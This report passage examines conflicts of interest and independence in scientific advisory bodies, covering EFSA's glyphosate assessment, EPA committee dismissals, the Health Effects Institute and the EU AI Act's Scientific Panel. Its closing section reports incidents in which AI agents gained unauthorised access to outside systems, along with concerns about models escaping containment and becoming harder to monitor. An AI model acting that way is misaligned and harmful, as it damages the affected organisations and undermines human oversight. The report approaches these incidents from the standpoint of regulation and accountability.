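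The counts therefore measure how common ties were under one definition, but not how much those ties changed EFSA's conclusions. Researchers could compare individual votes on US drug committees, but EFSA's panels normally adopt opinions by consensus. The fall from almost three in five to 46 percent is also hard to interpret because the panels' membership changed between the two reports.

### Glyphosate: the same chemical, two conclusions

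Glyphosate went on sale in the 1970s as Monsanto's Roundup and became the world's most widely used herbicide. When its EU approval came up for renewal, a group of manufacturers led by Monsanto submitted the required studies and a summary of published research. Germany prepared the first assessment for the other EU countries, and its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) wrote the part on human health. EFSA then organised a review by experts from national authorities.

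In November 2015, eight months after IARC's classification, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. Experts from every participating EU country except Sweden supported EFSA's conclusion. The table sets out the main differences.

| Issue | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Publicly available studies and data | Published studies plus full reports of unpublished company studies |
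| Substance | Glyphosate and products that contain it | Mainly glyphosate itself |
| Human studies | Limited evidence of a link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer | Very limited and inconclusive evidence |
| Animal studies | Sufficient evidence of cancer | Tumours not convincingly due to glyphosate |
| Damage to genes | Strong evidence | Glyphosate unlikely to damage DNA |

EFSA and IARC disagreed about what the animal and laboratory studies of glyphosate showed. A common explanation, that EFSA considers realistic exposures and IARC does not, accounts for only part of the dispute, because EFSA also judged whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all.

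The mouse studies show how this could happen. BfR first relied on tests that compared each dose group with untreated animals. IARC gave weight to trend tests, which measure whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. When BfR looked at trends, it found several statistically significant increases. It still attributed them to chance or very high doses, partly because tumour rates fell within the range seen in untreated mice in other studies. Both approaches involve judgment. Trend tests can detect an effect too small to show up in any single group, but running many tests on many tumour types will also produce some false positives.

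In a 2016 article, Christopher Portier, the Invited Specialist at IARC's meeting, and more than 90 other scientists argued that EFSA had dismissed real tumour increases and relied on company studies that outsiders could not fully check. Portier had become a paid consultant to lawyers suing Monsanto, so he too had a financial interest in the dispute.

Two careful groups can reach different conclusions because they rely on different studies. In a 2019 article, Charles Benbrook, who also worked as an expert witness against Monsanto, compared IARC's review with one by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the US review, 99 percent of the unpublished company tests for genetic damage were negative, while 70 percent of the published tests that IARC used were positive. The difference cannot be attributed to company bias alone, because the published tests more often used commercial weedkillers,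 which contain other ingredients, and journals may prefer positive results.

Later evidence did not settle the dispute in IARC's favour. A 2018 analysis of more than 54,000 licensed pesticide users in the United States found no overall link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. ECHA's risk committee concluded in 2017 and again in 2022 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. EFSA's conclusion may therefore be correct even if parts of its process were poor.

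### The applicants' words in the German assessment

The German assessment contained long passages from the manufacturers' application. In 2019 Stefan Weber, a plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher, a biochemist at an environmental group, analysed it for members of the European Parliament. They classified about half of the text in the chapters on published health studies as plagiarism. Some of the copied passages contained the manufacturers' judgments on whether independent studies were reliable. BfR had also copied the manufacturers' explanation of how they had evaluated the published research and presented it as a description of its own method.

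BfR rejected the charge of plagiarism. It said that authorities routinely reuse an applicant's text after checking it, and that it had added its own comments where it disagreed. EFSA made a similar defence in 2017, saying that much of the disputed text summarised studies the applicants had to submit by law. National experts had then reviewed the assessment, and the public had a chance to comment.

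When an authority copies a judgment that an independent study is unreliable, readers cannot tell whether the authority reached that judgment itself. This is much more serious than copying a description of how many rats received each dose, which saves time and may avoid mistakes. The first draft may also influence even an honest reviewer, much as suggested answers swayed the students in Cain's experiment.

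This did not require a company employee to have a seat at BfR or EFSA. An AI panel could have the same problem if it pasted a developer's safety report into a draft and then edited it. It could reduce the risk by marking all company text and having its own members write every judgment about the quality of a study. For glyphosate's next renewal, the EU assigned the first assessment to four countries instead of one, which made it less likely that a single authority's habits would determine the draft.

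### The retracted review

The manufacturers also influenced the published literature. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that found no health risk to humans from Roundup under normal use. In a 2015 internal email, made public through lawsuits in 2017, a Monsanto scientist suggested that company staff could write a new paper and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names". He recalled that the company had handled the 2000 review that way.

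The journal retracted the review in late November 2025. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, gave several reasons. The conclusions about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed at the time. The emails suggested that Monsanto employees had helped write the text without being named as authors, and the named authors may have received undisclosed payments from the company. Williams, the only surviving author, did not respond to the journal's concerns. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the article had acknowledged the company's help.

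The retraction means readers cannot rely on the review, but it does not establish that glyphosate causes cancer or that the underlying experiments were false. The review had a long time to influence other work before it was retracted. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes found in *The Afterlife of a Ghost-Written Paper* (2025) that it was among the most cited 0.1 percent of papers on glyphosate, and that authors kept citing it after the emails became public, mostly without mentioning the problem.

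EFSA had considered the ghostwriting allegations in 2017 and concluded that they would not change its assessment even if true. The 2000 review and another disputed review were only two of about 700 references on toxicity to mammals, and EFSA's experts had examined the original studies. This is a good answer to the charge that EFSA simply trusted a ghostwritten article, but a weaker one to concerns about the evidence as a whole, because manufacturers had also paid for many of the original studies.

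The EU renewed glyphosate's approval for five years in 2017 and for another ten in 2023. Under the 2025 rules on disagreements, EFSA would have to try to write a joint public report with a body that reached a different conclusion. IARC is not an EU agency and could decline to take part, but even a draft explaining which studies and statistical choices caused the disagreement would have helped readers in 2015.

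### Opening the evidence

The glyphosate dispute helped produce a remedy that addresses evidence rather than committee membership. More than a million people signed a petition calling for a ban on glyphosate and for EU pesticide assessments to rely only on published studies commissioned by public authorities. The Commission rejected the ban but proposed new transparency rules. In March 2019, while lawmakers were completing the rules, the EU's General Court ruled that EFSA had wrongly withheld details of unpublished cancer studies on glyphosate.

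The Transparency Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2019 and began to apply in March 2021, changed several steps in an assessment:

- Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application, before the studies begin.
- If a company submits a study it did not notify, or leaves out one it did, it must give a valid reason. Otherwise EFSA will not accept the application, and a corrected one faces a six-month delay.
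- EFSA publishes the supporting studies and data once it accepts an application, apart from information that meets set tests for confidentiality. It then asks the public whether other relevant data exist.
- When an approval is due for renewal, the company must announce its planned studies, and outsiders can comment on their design.
- In exceptional cases, the Commission can pay for a study to check disputed evidence.

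Advance notice of a test makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result. In the economists' disclosure model, a company hides results that score below 0.41 if the panel is 50 percent sure that the test took place, but only those below 0.09 if the panel is 99 percent sure. With a register, the panel can be that sure without having to guess what a company has in its files.

The rule covers studies for EU applications, so a company might not have to give notice of a study it ran for a regulator elsewhere, although pesticide law separately requires applicants to submit known evidence of harm. This gap matters because companies had given the missing studies of nervous-system development to US regulators but not to European ones. Advance notice also doesn't stop a company from choosing a strain of animal that is insensitive to the chemical or from avoiding a question. The public comments on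 planned renewal studies could help, but only if someone with enough expertise has time to read the plans.

Publication does not provide that expertise either. An academic group may need months to reanalyse a large set of animal data, and nobody pays for this work. The volume of published files could even worsen the information capture that Wagner described. Public funding for reanalysis would make the new openness more useful.

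The regulation also lets companies ask EFSA for advice before they apply, but the staff who give this advice cannot work on the later scientific assessment. At the 2025 forum, EFSA's executive director, Nikolaus Kriz, wanted more cooperation with applicants to avoid delays, while the consumer representative, Agustín Reyna, worried that such advice would take staff away from scientific work. Both concerns are reasonable for an agency with around 600 staff. Kriz also said that the regulation was making the science more open to outside scrutiny, but that confidentiality rules still caused difficulties. Public access to the evidence lets others look for bias, but there is no good measurement yet of whether company studies have become less biased.

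An AI version would need to define which tests require notice. The panel could limit the requirement to tests that a developer intends to use to support a safety claim, because developers test models continually and notice of every test would give the panel too many trivial entries. The notice would include the planned method and the result that would count as a failure. The panel would also need to keep results that could help an attacker confidential.

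Enforcement may be the hardest part to copy. EFSA can refuse to start an assessment when a company breaks the notification rules, and the company then cannot get its product approved. A purely advisory AI panel could only record that a developer had withheld a test, unless a regulator with power over the developer agreed to act on that record.

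## Advisory committees of the US Environmental Protection Agency

The conflict-of-interest rules at ECHA and EFSA deal mainly with money from industry. In October 2017 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that the agency's own research grants threatened its advisers' independence. Since then, two incoming administrations have dismissed every member of EPA's two main scientific committees and appointed their own choices.

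### Fair balance and two kinds of member

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers about 1,000 committees that advise US agencies. It requires agencies to balance each committee's membership in points of view and in the skills its work needs. *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, describes two kinds of member. A representative speaks for a group with a stake in the matter, such as a trade association, and is generally not subject to federal ethics rules. A "special government employee" gives their own expert judgment, should have no conflict of interest, and must file a confidential financial disclosure form.

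EPA decides whether each advisory committee member will speak for an interested group or give a personal judgment. This is close to the distinction between a stakeholder forum and a scientific panel, but it applies to individual members. A Dow toxicologist could speak for Dow on one committee and give a personal judgment on another while still working for Dow.

The balance requirement applies to both representatives and experts, although it suits representatives better. An agency can count the seats it gives to farmers, companies and campaign groups, but it is much less clear how to balance experts who are not supposed to represent anyone. A board of toxicologists, statisticians and economists might look balanced because they know different things, or unbalanced because they all work at universities. According to GAO, courts had either refused to rule on such questions or deferred heavily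 to the agency.

The members of the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee are special government employees. The board usually has 40 to 50 members and reviews the science behind EPA's major decisions. The clean air committee has seven members and advises on national limits for six common pollutants, including soot and ozone. By law, it must include a physician, someone from a state air pollution agency and a member of the National Academy of Sciences. EPA's administrator, whom the president appoints, makes the final choice of members for both.

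### The ban on grant holders

Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred scientists who held EPA grants from serving on any EPA advisory committee. Announcing the directive in EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), he said that the agency's science "shouldn't be political science". According to EHS Daily Advisor (2019), he argued in his memo that grants create "financial entanglements" that could interfere with objective advice, or appear to. The directive also called for more state, tribal and local officials on the committees, members from more regions, and regular turnover.

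Pruitt's argument has some force, because a professor who relies on EPA for research money has a reason to avoid annoying the agency and perhaps to find that pollution needs more study. But EPA generally awards its research grants through competitive peer review and cannot dictate the results, so a grant gives officials less influence over a professor than a consulting contract gives a company over its consultant.

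The directive's exemptions are harder to defend. Agri-Pulse's *New policy on EPA science panels excludes EPA grant recipients* (2017) quotes a clause that exempted state, tribal and local agencies receiving EPA grants. A state official's department may depend on EPA money as much as a professor's laboratory does, although the official may not benefit personally. The directive also placed no new limit on people who worked for companies EPA regulates. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GAO Report on EPA's Science Advisory Panels* describes the policy as excluding academics by redefining a conflict of interest.

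### Counting the members

GAO compared the Science Advisory Board's membership before and about 15 months after three presidential inaugurations. The count for the board that EPA appointed in April 2026 comes from Bloomberg Law's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026). GAO and Bloomberg Law may classify a few people differently.

| Date | Academic members | Share of the board |
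|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 33 of 40 | 83% |
| March 2010 | 32 of 39 | 82% |
| January 2013 | 40 of 49 | 82% |
| April 2014 | 37 of 51 | 73% |
| January 2017 | 36 of 47 | 77% |
| March 2018 | 22 of 44 | 50% |
| April 2026 | 21 of 37 | 57% |

The change was larger on EPA's Board of Scientific Counselors, which reviews the agency's research. Between January 2017 and March 2018, the number of academics fell from 11 of 17 members to 3 of 15, while the number of members from industry rose from 1 to 3 and the number of government officials rose from 3 to 6.

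The grant ban was only one cause. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *EPA* reported that the policy also effectively ended a custom of giving members a second three-year term. EPA enforced the ban unevenly across its 22 committees, according to E&E News' *Uneven enforcement follows Pruitt edict on science panels*. EPA told GAO that it had deliberately cut the academic share of the Science Advisory Board because 77 percent was too much for "one stakeholder group". Republican Representative Ralph Norman raised a similar concern about balance at a 2019 hearing, according to Courthouse News.

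Calling academics a stakeholder group treats a scientific board as a forum whose seats should be divided among sectors. University scientists do share interests, including research funding, and may know too little about how factories operate. But a university rarely gains or loses much from a particular limit on soot, while a steelmaker can.

GAO also found that EPA did not follow its own appointment procedure, under which staff normally write down whom they recommend and why. For 20 appointments to the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee in fiscal year 2018, managers asked for briefings instead and chose from the full list of nominees. EPA argued that the briefings allowed a more thorough discussion, but as a result the appointment files contained no staff recommendation to compare with the final choice.

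Checks on conflicts of interest were also weak. Of 74 disclosure forms from members of eight EPA committees, 17 lacked an ethics official's signature certifying that the member complied with the rules. GAO did not examine whether any of these members had a conflict. At times in 2017, EPA's ethics office had fewer than three full-time posts, so it could hardly check the work of the more than 100 officials to whom it had delegated most of its duties.

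### What the courts decided

Three groups of plaintiffs challenged the directive. Federal judges dismissed two of the cases in 2019, but the third, brought by the Natural Resources Defense Council in New York, succeeded in February 2020. The judge found that EPA had not given a reasoned explanation for abandoning its long-standing practice of letting grant holders serve. Appeals courts revived the other two cases that spring. The court in Boston held that judges can review whether an agency has met the balance requirement, and the court in Washington, like the New York judge, faulted EPA for failing to justify the change.

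After the New York court struck down the grant ban, EPA (2020) announced in June that it would not appeal. The agency added that it could still regulate its committees' membership, including the participation of grant holders. That was a fair reading of the ruling, because the court had objected to EPA's reasoning and had not ruled that a grant could never be a conflict. A later administrator could try to reinstate the ban with a better explanation.

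The decision also came too late to undo two years of appointments. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, had disbanded the specialist group that was helping the clean air committee review the limits on soot. In 2019 the committee's seven remaining advisers could not agree on whether the annual limit was strict enough. A group of the dismissed specialists met on their own and recommended a lower limit. EPA kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. Under the next administration, a new committee agreed that the limit was too weak, and EPA lowered it to 9 in 2024. New studies had appeared by then, so the change in members may explain only part of the change in advice.

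Advisers do not always favour the administration that chose them. The Science Advisory Board sharply criticised several of EPA's proposed rollbacks during Trump's first term, although his administration had appointed many of its members. EPA Administrator Andrew Wheeler then took away ordinary members' role in choosing which proposed rules to examine, according to *'Do what y'all need to do'* (Reilly, 2025).

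### Two complete replacements

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's administrator, dismissed every member of both committees. His reasons included the court's decision on the grant ban and Wheeler's treatment of the soot specialists. Regan later reappointed some of the dismissed members, and two Trump appointees were among the seven members of the new clean air committee, as The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported.

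Regan had a reasonable case for reopening the appointments, since EPA had made many of them under an unlawful rule. But he also removed people whose selection may have had nothing to do with that rule, and set a precedent for the next administration.

On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump returned to office, EPA again dismissed everyone on both committees. Reilly examined about 100 pages of internal emails and found no discussion of the reasons, although EPA had redacted what appear to be drafts of the dismissal notice. The official who ran the committees' staff office learned of the decision late that day, when he had to pass it on. Some members were only months into three-year appointments. EPA later said it wanted to reverse the committees' "politicization" under Biden, but it had not identified any specific irregularity in how Regan appointed the new members.

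The clean air committee then had no members for more than 13 months. In March 2026 Lee Zeldin, Trump's EPA administrator, appointed seven people (EPA, *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory*, 2026). Two work for companies (the steelmaker Nucor and Orion Engineered Carbons), two work for state environmental agencies, two are affiliated with consultancies, and one is an eye doctor. Reilly and Guillén (2026), in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*, note that academics usually make up most of the committee, but Zeldin chose none of the many who were nominated.

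An eye doctor now fills the seat on the EPA's air pollution advisory board that the law reserves for a physician. *Eye Doctor Named to Air Pollution Advisory Board Draws Pushback* (Joselow, 2026) reports that earlier members in that seat were lung specialists, heart specialists and others who had studied the effects of air pollution. The appointment satisfies the law's wording but brings little of the expertise that earlier members had.

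The chair, Tony Cox, is a consultant who also led the committee during the disputed soot review. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* calls Cox and another new member, Stanley Young, eminent figures and acknowledges that the association has ties to both. It also says that Young's 2021 dismissal from the Science Advisory Board was of "dubious legality". A ban on company employees would have excluded only two of the seven members and added no academics.

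The new Science Advisory Board is more mixed. Of its 37 members, 21 come from universities, a higher share than in 2018, and five come from industry. The mix varies by subject. EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026) shows that five members also sit on the board's subcommittee for chemical assessments. Two work for chemical companies (Chemours and Dow), two for consultancies and one for a university. The three members who also sit on the economics subcommittee are all academics, as are the three on the radiation subcommittee. An overall cap on industry members would not stop an administrator from concentrating them where their employers have the most at stake.

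The law requires another EPA committee, which reviews assessments of chemicals, to include members from industry, labour, public health and public interest groups. EPA (2026) stressed this variety when it announced new members in July. The next day the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, accused the agency of filling the committee with industry representatives (*Trump EPA stacks science panel with chemical industry insiders*, 2026). Both descriptions could be accurate, because a committee can include every required group and still give one too much weight.

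An administration can also leave a committee empty, a problem that conflict-of-interest rules cannot fix. Members of EPA's committee on children's health finished their terms in February 2026. EPA had indicated that it would fill the seats by March, but it had appointed no successors by 30 September, when former members wrote *Former CHPAC members urge EPA to restore Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee* (2026).

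### The Health Effects Institute

EPA and the car industry created a different arrangement in 1980 when they set up the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit research body in Massachusetts. They fund it jointly, but neither runs it. EPA, vehicle makers and others advise on research priorities for its five-year plans. A research committee then invites proposals and selects studies, subject to final approval by an independent board. A separate review committee examines each finished study and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal grants. The sponsors can therefore influence what is studied but have no formal role in judging the findings.

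The institute's best-known test came from a dispute over the Harvard Six Cities study. Researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six US cities for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study using American Cancer Society data also found a link between fine particles and deaths. When EPA relied on both studies to set new limits in 1997, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality and did not want to release their records.

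Harvard instead gave the institute access to the data. The institute chose an outside team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and supervised by an expert panel. The team first checked samples of the electronic data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the original calculations. It then tried other statistical models and looked for other explanations, such as differences in income or climate between cities.

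The team's 2000 report put the difference in death rates at 28 percent, almost the same as Harvard's figure. It also found that the link was stronger among people with less education and that deaths in the American Cancer Society data were also associated with sulphur dioxide, neither of which the original authors had emphasised. A review that reported only agreement would probably have been less persuasive to sceptics.

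The reanalysis gave critics an independent check of the raw data and let Harvard keep its promise to the participants. Neither side could easily dismiss the result as the other's work, because EPA and the car makers had both paid for it and neither had chosen the analysts. In its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Health Effects Institute recalls that people applauded the reanalysis as a landmark. This is the institute's own account, but the reanalysis did largely settle whether Harvard had done its calculations correctly.

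The wider dispute continued. A congressional committee subpoenaed the data from EPA in 2013, and in 2018 EPA proposed limiting its use of studies whose data were not public. Others, including Cox, accepted that pollution and deaths were associated but questioned whether the pollution caused the deaths.

In *HEI Sponsors*, the Health Effects Institute describes its funding from EPA and vehicle makers as typically balanced, but its recent accounts show a less even split. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. EPA also paid $5.1 million under separate contracts for energy research, which brought its share of the institute's income to 56 percent, compared with 40 percent from industry. In September 2025 EPA awarded the institute a further $15 million over five years for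 air pollution research, an average of $3 million a year. Industry may therefore continue to contribute more than EPA to the original air pollution programme.

In June 2025 the institute had about $2.1 million in reserves that donors had not restricted to particular uses, enough for only about seven weeks of spending. EPA could therefore seriously damage the institute by withdrawing its funding, but it could not replace the board or the reviewers in a day, as it did with its own committees.

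METR's reviews of AI developers already work in much the same way. But the Six Cities researchers wanted someone to confirm their work, whereas a developer with an unfavourable result might refuse a review.

### Who appoints the panel

If EPA had heard from companies only through a separate forum, its administrators could still have dismissed every scientist, left the seats empty, or chosen scientists who had no company ties but shared the administrators' views. An AI panel would face the same danger if one government could dismiss and appoint its members.

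Fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct or a serious conflict of interest, would have prevented the mass dismissals of 2021 and 2025 but not the shift that began in 2017, when EPA changed the membership mainly by deciding who could join or stay. If a third of a panel's seats come up each year, a new government can fill two-thirds of them within two years. Having several institutions choose the members would make such a shift harder. Letting members stay until their successors arrive would remove the incentive to leave seats empty.

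The panel's founding rules should define a conflict of interest and apply the same test to money from companies, governments and charities. Many AI safety researchers, for example, depend on philanthropic grants. If an official could declare those grants a conflict while ignoring consulting fees from developers, they could change the panel's outlook without appointing any company employees.

Strong protection from dismissal also protects advisers whom an earlier administration chose unfairly. If Regan had been unable to remove anyone, he would have had to keep advisers whom EPA had selected under an unlawful rule. An independent body could review disputed appointments one by one, which would correct unfair choices without letting a new administration dismiss the whole panel.

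## The EU AI Act's Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts scientists and stakeholders in separate bodies. The Scientific Panel consists of independent experts who advise on the risks of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Advisory Forum brings together companies, civil society groups and academics. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of both on 1 June. Two months later, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models.

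### What each body does

Article 67 of the AI Act sets up the Forum and Article 68 the Panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds detailed rules for the Panel.

| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 experts, serving as individuals | 174 members from companies, civil society and academia |
| Employees of AI companies | Excluded | Admitted |
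| Declarations of interests | Published | Not required by Article 67 |
| Subject | Mainly general-purpose AI models and their risks | The whole AI Act |
| Advises | AI Office and national authorities | Commission and AI Board |
| Acts without a request | Yes, by issuing alerts | No, it gives opinions on request |
| Access to companies' confidential documents | Up to three members per task, through the AI Office | None |
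| Chairs | Commission appoints a chair and vice-chair whom the Panel recommends | Members elect two co-chairs |

The AI Board consists of representatives of the EU's member countries. The European Commission chose the Advisory Forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats on the Forum, as do three European standards organisations.

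No rule requires the Forum to advise the Panel or the Panel to answer the Forum. This separates the two more strictly than the Oxford proposal for the UN, in which an industry council would comment on the scientists' drafts. A company on the EU's Forum has no right to see a draft Panel opinion, which prevents it from softening the text but also from correcting mistakes.

The Panel has a narrower job than the proposed UN committee. It advises a regulator on questions such as how to test a model and whether the model is powerful enough to fall under the Act's strictest rules, rather than writing an annual report on AI risk. Its conclusions could therefore soon cost a particular company money, which gives the company a strong reason to influence them.

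### Who can join the Panel

During their two-year term, members cannot work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into use under their own name, so the rule covers many companies besides the largest developers.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) assessed experts by the same test when they applied. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, so someone who left a developer just before the deadline could have joined the Panel about eight and a half months later. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, makes its experts wait two years. A shorter wait is useful in AI because knowledge of the newest models goes out of date quickly. Two members,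 Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, previously worked at OpenAI.

The declaration form covers jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, advisory boards and research funding over the past five years, including funding that went to the expert's institution. It also covers patents, expert testimony and the interests of close relatives. Experts must declare ties to governments and non-profits as well as companies. The Commission publishes the forms, whereas the IPCC keeps its forms confidential.

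Experts must declare any current investment of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the Panel's work, and any holding that carries at least 5 percent of the votes in such a company. Similar holdings in chemical companies disqualify a person at the European Chemicals Agency, but for the AI Panel the Commission decides case by case. It can reject the expert, or appoint them but exclude them from certain meetings, drafts or votes.

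The ban on contracts applies to the expert personally. It is unclear whether the ban would exclude someone whose employer tests models for a developer under contract, or whose laboratory is funded by a developer's grant. The grant would at least appear on the form.

An article in Tech Policy Press, written before the appointments, argued that the best AI researchers often have some contact with industry, through grants, testing contracts or policy work. The author considered this acceptable if enough members had no such ties and the Panel was impartial as a group. The voting records of US drug committees give this view some support, since removing members with conflicts rarely changed the majority. But a rapporteur leads the work on each Panel opinion and prepares it with up to two contributors. An impartial majority offers less protection if the people who write the first draft have ties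 to the company concerned.

The European Commission says most members work at universities and the rest at public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. According to the University of Cambridge, the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and four other members are current or former researchers at the same Cambridge centre. Another member, Mantas Mazeika, works for the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit (CAIS, 2026). People who have spent years warning about a risk may be inclined to find it, and companies have made this charge against IARC's cancer researchers too. Five members can't decide a vote of 60 on their own, but they could have disproportionate influence if the others defer to them.

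Nationality also limits the choice of experts. At least four-fifths of members must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else. The Commission filled 11 of them, two with Americans. Many of the people who build or test the most advanced models work in the United States and Britain, so this quota may exclude as much expertise as the rule on company ties does.

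### The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' objections

In September 2024, before the Commission had published draft rules for the Panel, Shrishak and Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of managing them. They argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that this would not be difficult, since the Commission and EU governments already fund the best academics in their fields.

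ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) responded to the draft that November. The table compares its requests with the final rules.

| Issue | Draft | ICCL's request | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to providers | No financial or other interests | Make any declared conflict disqualifying | No job or relevant contract; the Commission judges other ties |
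| Time for the AI Office to answer the Panel | No limit | Set a maximum | Two weeks from a complete request |
| Refusals | No duty to publish | Publish decisions and reasons | The Panel gets the reasons; the AI Board gets regular reports |
| Trade secrets | AI Office must consider them | Delete the references | References kept |

ICCL got the deadline it wanted, but the rule on ties ended up weaker than the draft, which ICCL had already considered too loose. The Commission also dropped "absence of conflict of interest" from the criteria for choosing members. The draft needed some loosening because, read literally, it might have excluded anyone whose savings included technology shares, but a ban limited to shares in developers would have been a smaller change.

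ICCL argued that Panel members should get whatever information they need, including trade secrets, because they already have a legal duty of secrecy. The Commission evidently wanted more protection, and developers would have reason to worry about 60 people reading details of their security. Publishing the AI Office's refusals of Panel requests carries much less risk than sharing those details. Without publication, the Office could turn down most requests, and the public might take the Panel's silence about a model as reassurance.

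### How the Panel can get company information

The Panel doesn't depend on the Forum to learn what companies know. It can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, in several steps:

1. The Commission appoints a rapporteur and up to two contributors for a task, after consulting the Panel's chair.
2. At least a third of the Panel, or 20 of its 60 members, authorise the rapporteur to make a request.
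3. The rapporteur explains why the task is impossible without the information and why the request asks for no more than necessary.
4. The AI Office weighs the request against the protection of trade secrets. It can refuse, but must give the Panel its reasons.
5. If the AI Office agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company.
6. Only the rapporteur and contributors may read the answer, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can still deny them access if it foresees a security risk.

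Under the AI Act, a developer that ignores a request, or answers it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly, risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A formal answer is therefore much closer to checkable disclosure, which is preferable in economic theory to unchecked advice. A company can leave out information that doesn't suit it when advising the Forum without risking a similar penalty.

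The Commission can also appoint Panel members to evaluate a model directly, and the Act allows the Commission to demand access to the model, including its source code. Of these routes, only evaluation doesn't rely on the developer's own description of its model.

Hearings with stakeholders are a less formal way to gather evidence. If at least three members ask for one, the chair may have the Panel's secretariat organise it. The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. Publication guards against private lobbying, but it makes hearings a poor way to reach a company's worried safety researchers, who may not want their employer to know they took part.

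### Qualified alerts

The Panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. The Panel can issue one if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest rules. Members can start work on an alert without a request. Issuing an alert requires a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes on a full Panel.

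The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide what to do. It can ask the company for information, have the model evaluated, or move towards measures that could lead to the model's removal from the EU market. It can also close the alert, and the rules do not require it to publish a reason. Alerts are not on the list of documents that the Panel's secretariat must publish.

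Several details could make alerts rare. Because the rule counts all members, anyone who withdraws over a conflict of interest effectively counts as a vote against. If 10 members withdrew, an alert would need 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62 percent. If an alert relied on confidential company documents, only three members could have read them, so at least 28 of the 31 supporters would have to trust their colleagues' account. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid.

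The Panel's rules of procedure could allow a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless members object. That would help busy, part-time experts act, but their silence would be a weak basis for a serious accusation against a company.

### Independence from the Commission

Article 68 of the AI Act forbids members of the Scientific Panel to seek or take instructions from anyone, but they depend on the Commission at almost every stage. The Commission chooses them, appoints their chair and picks the people who draft their opinions. Its AI Office and in-house research centre together provide the Panel's secretariat, which also manages conflicts of interest.

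The regulation limits removal to experts who resign or break the rules on independence or secrecy, which is better protection than advisers have at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The call for experts adds a vaguer ground, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively". All the original terms end in 2028, so the Commission could then replace the entire Panel without dismissing anyone. Staggered terms would reduce this risk.

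The Commission enforces the AI Act but also wants European businesses to use more AI, so it has its own reasons to favour some findings over others. A Panel free of company ties could still come under pressure from officials who think its advice is bad for growth.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October, the AI Office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their AI agents gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The companies had already volunteered some documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends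 Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

On 9 October the Panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and self-improving AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Panel has since contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

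Asking a developer for every incident is a good way to deal with selective disclosure, because the developer risks a fine if it leaves one out. The Panel does not need to know beforehand which incidents happened. If disclosure were voluntary, the developer could describe only the incidents that newspapers had already covered.

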